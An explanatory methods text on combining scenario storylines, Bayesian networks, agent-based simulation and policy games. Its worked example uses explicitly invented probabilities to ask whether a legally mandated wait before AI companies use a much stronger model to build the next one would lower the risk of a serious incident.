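Joseph Alcamo described the procedure in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001). A panel drafts storylines, which are written accounts of how the world might change. A scenario team turns each storyline into numerical inputs, such as a rate of economic growth, and modellers calculate the environmental effects. The panel then revises the storylines in response to the results, and the cycle repeats until both the storylines and the numbers are acceptable. The drafts then go out for general review. Alcamo's sample timetable for an international project takes three years.

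An early example was the World Water Vision, a set of scenarios for the world's fresh water in 2025. Alcamo (2008), in *The SAS Approach*, recalls that some of the panel's 17 members at first wanted stories, to reach a large public, while others wanted numbers, which scientists and engineers would expect. The panel decided to use both, and the models helped check the stories, for example by showing whether the assumed population growth fitted what a story said about water use. The participants went through this cycle of writing and modelling twice. Alcamo thinks the combination helped the scenarios raise public awareness, though he was on the panel himself.

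The weak point is the step from words to numbers, which Alcamo calls the conversion problem. The World Water Vision converted its storylines into model inputs by "best judgment". Suppose that in one storyline, protests and a lack of money slow the spread of irrigation. One modeller might enter growth of 5 percent over thirty years and another 10 percent, and both figures would fit the text. The model then produces results that look exact. Alcamo warns that an estimate of 22 gigatons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 can give people a false sense of knowing the future.

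One remedy is to ask the people who wrote the scenario to estimate the model's parameters. Kok, Bärlund and colleagues (2015), in *European participatory scenario development*, show how stakeholders can do this directly. This removes one layer of interpretation, though the estimates are still guesses.

Language models can now do some of the translation. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant plain descriptions of two planning problems and asked for the variables, the relations between them and a working program. They got acceptable results after a few rounds of human checking. One problem, about pollution in a lake, is a standard benchmark with public code, so the model may have been trained on the answer. The other, about bidding in an electricity market, is a better test because earlier studies had programmed it in different ways. This help makes modelling faster,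 but someone still has to decide what number a word like "slowly" stands for.

### The proposal and its terms

The example below adds an argument model to the stories and the simulation, and applies all three to a proposal from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that the law should make AI companies wait before they use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. He argues in the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*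 (2026) reports that Anthropic will itself wait 14 days, a period that could grow.

The question for the analysis is whether a mandatory wait would lower the chance of a serious incident. All the probabilities in the example are invented, so they don't support a verdict on the proposal.

Before estimating anything, the analyst has to fix the terms, because three different groups of people are going to use them:

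- A serious incident is an event involving an advanced AI model that does at least $1 billion of damage. The clock starts when the leading company finishes training a much stronger model and stops a year later.
- The new model has one dangerous fault, which testing may or may not find before the company puts the model to work.
- Race pressure is high if the company expects a rival to match the new model within three months. Otherwise it is low.
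- Rivals are bound if every developer close enough to compete has to observe the same wait.

The scope of the rule also needs a definition. The proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of the wait by assuming that it applies to every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. The example uses the same assumption.

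### An argument about testing time

The basic argument for the wait is that more time lets testers find more faults, and a company that has found a fault can usually prevent the incident. Race pressure works against this because a hurried company tests less thoroughly. The analyst can write this as a small Bayesian network in which the wait and race pressure directly affect whether testing finds the fault, which in turn affects whether an incident follows.

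Suppose experts put the chance of an incident at 2 percent if testing finds the fault and 20 percent if it doesn't. If *d* is the chance of finding it,

risk = d × 2% + (1 − d) × 20%

The experts also estimate *d* for each combination of its causes:

| Wait | Race pressure | Chance of finding the fault | Risk of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6% |
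| Yes | High | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11.0% |
| No | Low | 0.6 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2% |
| No | High | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.6% |

Nobody has yet studied how the wait would affect race pressure, so the analyst starts by giving high pressure a probability of 0.5 in both cases:

without the wait: 0.5 × 9.2 + 0.5 × 14.6 = 11.9%

with the wait: 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 11.0 = 8.3%

The wait lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points at any level of race pressure, as long as the wait doesn't change that level, because waiting raises the chance of finding the fault by 0.2 whether pressure is low or high. If the probability of high pressure were 0.9, the risk would be 14.1 percent without the wait and 10.5 percent with it. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the wait would make the AI industry more or less competitive, which the argument model doesn't show, and can skip a long debate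 about how competitive the industry is now.

### Race pressure in two scenarios

The answer probably depends on which companies have to wait. If the rule binds all the competitors, none of them can use a new model to catch up quickly, so a company can take its time. If it binds only some, the others can use their new models immediately while the leader waits. The two scenarios differ only in whether the rule binds rivals.

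An agent-based model can estimate, for each scenario, the probability that the leading developer expects a rival to match its new model within three months. A simple version might have six developers, whose capabilities rise faster when they use their newest models for research. Each simulated month, the developers decide how much to spend on research and when to release models. The analyst runs the program 1,000 times for each scenario and counts the runs in which the leader expects a match. Suppose the count is 200 if rivals are bound and 800 if they aren't, which gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Another 1,000 runs without any wait give 500, so the original figure of 0.5 still holds for that case.

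The analyst puts the new probabilities into the network and leaves the table for finding faults as it was:

with the wait, rivals bound: 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 11.0 = 6.7%

with the wait, rivals not bound: 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 11.0 = 9.9%

Without the wait, the risk is still 11.9 percent. The wait lowers the risk in both scenarios, by more than before if rivals are bound and by less if they aren't. No amount of race pressure could reverse this result, because the risk under the wait would be 11.0 percent even if high pressure were certain. An analyst who stopped here could report that the wait is robust and that nobody needs to estimate the chance of binding the rivals.

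Sampling error changes these risks by less than 0.1 point, so the simulated companies' decision rules are the main thing to question.

People have already simulated the real proposal, but their results don't fit into this network. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project and found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two sets of results are broadly similar, but this is weak confirmation because both rely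 on the project's modelling.

Both simulations produce dates, but no variable in the network is a date. To use the dates, the analyst would have to add a claim about how much safer each month of delay makes the world, which is much harder to estimate than the delay. The simulated developers should still copy one behaviour from these simulations. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the program instead made a waiting company stop all its research, it would exaggerate how far the company falls behind, and therefore how often race pressure is high when rivals aren't bound.

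### What the players add

The analyst then runs an exercise in which players take the roles of the leading company, a domestic competitor, a foreign developer that the rule doesn't bind, two governments and the agency that enforces the wait. In the second turn, the leading company finishes a much stronger model and has to wait. The foreign developer finishes one a few weeks later, uses it for research the same day and skips most of its tests. By the fourth turn, the foreign developer has the most capable model in the world.

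The network leaves this out. It covers faults that the leader's testers might miss, but the only effect of rivals it includes is that they make the leader hurry. The analyst therefore adds a variable for whether a rival overtakes the leader. The length of the wait and whether rivals are bound both have arrows to this variable, which has an arrow to the incident.

One game can't supply the probabilities, for the reasons that limit all evidence from games, so the analyst goes back to the experts. Suppose they put the chance that a rival overtakes within the year at 0.4 if the leader waits and rivals aren't bound, and at 0.1 in every other case. If a rival does overtake, they put the risk of a serious incident at 25 percent, counting incidents from any developer's models. The totals are then:

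without the wait: 0.9 × 11.9 + 0.1 × 25 = 13.2%

with the wait, rivals bound: 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 25 = 8.5%

with the wait, rivals not bound: 0.6 × 9.9 + 0.4 × 25 = 16.0%

The wait now raises the risk by nearly three points if rivals aren't bound. The conclusion looked robust after the simulation only because a variable was missing.

The new variable also raises the risk without the wait, from 11.9 to 13.2 percent, because a rival can overtake even a leader that doesn't wait. This is easy to forget because the players discovered the problem in a game about waiting. Comparing the new 16.0 percent with the old 11.9, rather than with 13.2, would overstate the harm from waiting in the unbound scenario by about half.

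### Break-even probability and regret

Since the better choice depends on whether rivals are bound, an official needs to judge whether the chance of that is above or below the break-even point. If *p* is the chance that rivals are bound, the two options carry equal risk when

p × 8.51 + (1 − p) × 15.95 = 13.21

which gives

p = (15.95 − 13.21) / (15.95 − 8.51) = 2.74 / 7.44 = 0.37

With these numbers, the wait lowers the risk if the chance of binding the rivals is above about 37 percent.

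The analysis needs the chance of a treaty if the government passes the law. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research partly to signal seriousness to China. If a waiting period sent a similar signal, passing the law would make a treaty more likely, and an estimate based on present policy would be too low.

An official who refuses to give any probability can compare the options by their regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best option in the same scenario:

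| | Risk if rivals are bound | Risk if they aren't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8.5% | 16.0% | 16.0 − 13.2 = 2.7 points |
| No wait | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2 − 8.5 = 4.7 points |

(The regrets come from the unrounded risks.) Choosing the option whose largest regret is smaller favours waiting. This rule uses no explicit probabilities, but with two options and two scenarios it always gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely. The break-even probability of binding the rivals is the regret of waiting divided by the sum of the two regrets, 2.74 / (2.74 + 4.70), so it is below one half exactly when waiting has the smaller regret. An official who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of binding the rivals should be wary of the rule.

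Another rule that needs no probabilities is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. It favours not waiting, because the worst result is 13.2 percent without waiting and 16.0 percent with it. Officials who disagree about which rule to use may really disagree about how likely an agreement is, and it would be better to discuss that openly.

The comparison so far counts only the risk of an incident. Amodei stresses the benefits of AI in medicine and science, and a wait postpones some of them. Suppose an official regards the delay as being as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. The break-even point then becomes

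(2.74 + 1) / 7.44 = 0.50

so if the same official puts the chance of binding the rivals at 50 percent, neither option is clearly better.

Laying out the results like this can also suggest a better option. The government might pass a law that takes effect only once rivals have accepted the same wait. If it could verify their acceptance perfectly, the risk would be 8.5 percent in one scenario and 13.2 in the other, and the regret would be zero in both. With each scenario equally likely, the average risk is 10.9 percent, compared with 12.2 for the unconditional wait and 13.2 for no wait. If a fifth of unbound rivals managed to pass as bound, the average would rise to

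0.5 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 13.2 + 0.1 × 16.0 = 11.1%

which is still lower than either of the original options. The calculation assumes that making the law conditional doesn't change the chance that rivals accept. It might, since each government could wait for the other to go first. That is something to try in a second exercise.

### Changing one input

The 0.4 chance that an unbound rival overtakes a waiting leader is a good number to vary. It has reversed the conclusion in one scenario, and it comes from a few experts whom the analyst questioned just after a dramatic game. Here are the results with everything else unchanged:

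| Chance of overtaking if the leader waits and rivals aren't bound | Risk in that case | Break-even chance that rivals are bound | Largest regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.9% | none | 0 |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 21% | 1.2 points |
| 0.4 | 16.0% | 37% | 2.7 points |
| 0.6 | 19.0% | 55% | 5.8 points |

In the first row, the wait lowers the risk even if rivals aren't bound, so there is no break-even point. The change happens where

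(1 − q) × 9.92 + q × 25 = 13.21

which gives *q* = 0.22. At the other end, waiting has the larger regret once *q* exceeds 0.53. Between 0.22 and 0.53, the regret rule favours the wait, but an official who is pessimistic enough about an agreement should reject it.

In the model, part of the real dispute would be about the value of *q*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that there are other ways to slow China down and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In the example, both claims are reasons for a lower *q*. If they lower it to 0.2, the wait doesn't need an international agreement.

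Lifland supports a wait of 60 to 90 days and would like a longer one. He thinks that making the risk very small probably requires international coordination, but he is talking about a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead. He and Amodei could therefore agree on *q* for a two-month wait and still disagree about what a government should do next. An analyst comparing a two-month wait with a two-year one would need a separate *q* for each, and probably separate estimates of how many more faults the testers would find. The 37 percent from this example does not apply to a longer delay.

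### Rules for passing results between the methods

Mistakes in a combined analysis are most likely where one group uses another group's result as an input. The example is small enough to show how much damage each kind of mistake can do.

A common time span matters more than it may appear to. Suppose the exercise covered two years of simulated time, and the experts who had watched it gave their chances of overtaking for two years, while everyone else was thinking of one. If the chance of overtaking is constant over time, a probability of 0.4 over two years is equivalent to

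1 − √0.6 = 0.23

over one year, and 0.1 is equivalent to 0.05. With the corrected figures, the risk is 12.6 percent without the wait, 7.6 percent with it if rivals are bound and 13.3 percent if they aren't. The break-even point falls from 37 to 13 percent. Nobody would have noticed the mistake from the diagram, because the variable has the same name in both versions.

Definitions cause similar trouble. The list of terms defines "high race pressure", but a player may say after the game that the pressure "rose sharply". A modeller without a simulation who had to turn that remark into a probability could as reasonably choose 0.6 as 0.8. Using 0.6 for the case with the wait and unbound rivals lowers the break-even point from 37 to 31 percent. That difference is tolerable, and the analyst can report it as a range. A more serious problem would arise if the player had meant something else by pressure,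 such as impatience from shareholders, which a wait might increase even if every rival were bound. The facilitator should therefore read out the definition and ask the players whether it was met.

Counting an effect twice can reverse the result. In the simulation, developers may shorten their tests when a rival gets close. The table for finding faults already allows for this, with 0.5 under high pressure instead of 0.8. Suppose the modeller sees the shortened tests in the simulation and lowers the 0.5 to 0.3 as well as raising the probability of high pressure. The risk with high pressure and the wait then becomes 14.6 percent, and the total for unbound rivals, before anyone has thought of overtaking, is

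0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 14.6 = 12.8%

This is higher than the 11.9 percent without the wait, so the analyst would conclude that the wait does harm. To avoid this, the analyst should use only one method to estimate each arrow in the diagram. The simulation estimates how the wait affects race pressure, and the experts estimate how race pressure affects testing. If the analyst later trusts the simulation more on testing, its figures should replace the experts' figures entirely.

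The 25 percent risk after a rival overtakes is the total risk in that case, so the calculation multiplies the leader's ordinary risk by 0.6 before adding 0.4 × 25. Adding 0.4 × 25 to the full 9.9 would wrongly give 19.9 percent. The analyst also has to ask whether the experts who gave the original 20 percent for a missed fault had already considered a rival getting ahead. If they had, the analyst needs to lower that figure when overtaking gets its own variable.

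The totals also assume that, within each scenario, overtaking is independent of race pressure. That is unlikely to be true, since a rival that is close behind both creates pressure and has the best chance of getting ahead. The analyst should state the assumption and try the opposite extreme. Suppose a rival overtakes only when pressure is high, while the overall chances stay at 0.4 and 0.1. If the leader waits and rivals aren't bound, half of the high-pressure cases then end in overtaking, and the risk is

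0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 11.0 + 0.4 × 25 = 15.5%

The other two totals become 12.9 percent without the wait and 8.1 percent with it if rivals are bound, and the break-even point moves from 37 to 35 percent. Assuming independence is harmless in this example, but it made an enormous difference in the MTAIR team's model of Carlsmith's argument. An analyst has to do the calculation to know whether the assumption matters.

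Finally, the analyst should keep a record of where each number came from and what would be a fair check on it:

| Input | Supplied by | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a fault | Experts | Trials in which somebody plants faults for testers to find |
| Risk after finding or missing a fault | Experts | Records of incidents and near misses |
| Chance of high race pressure | Agent-based model | Past release decisions by real companies |
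| Possibility that a rival overtakes | Exercise | Other groups of players, including foreign experts |
| Chance of overtaking, and the risk if it happens | Experts, after the exercise | A second panel that hasn't seen the game |
| Chance that rivals are bound | Left open | The official's own judgement, compared with the break-even point |

The record makes it harder to overstate the result. Most of these probabilities come from experts, possibly the same ones. The simulation supplies only the effect on race pressure, and the exercise supplies no probabilities. Writing that "three methods support this conclusion" would therefore wrongly suggest three independent confirmations. A critic who distrusts the agent-based model can also use the record to find its three probabilities and replace them without changing the rest.

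The next step in story-and-simulation would be a second round, in which the modeller could let simulated rivals overtake the leader and count how often it happens under high and low pressure. This would test the experts' estimate of 0.4 and remove the need for the independence assumption. The players could try the conditional law, or look for ways to pass off a much stronger model as a series of small improvements. Each round costs money and tries the officials' patience, and a project on AI can't take three years. It is reasonable to stop when the remaining doubts no longer affect the decision. If the break-even point stays between 30 and 45 percent in every plausible version, and all the officials put the chance of binding the rivals above 60 percent, another round is unlikely to change what they do. If they put it at 40 percent, the next piece of work should probably be a study of whether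 rivals would accept the wait, since better estimates of the other inputs may still leave the officials undecided.
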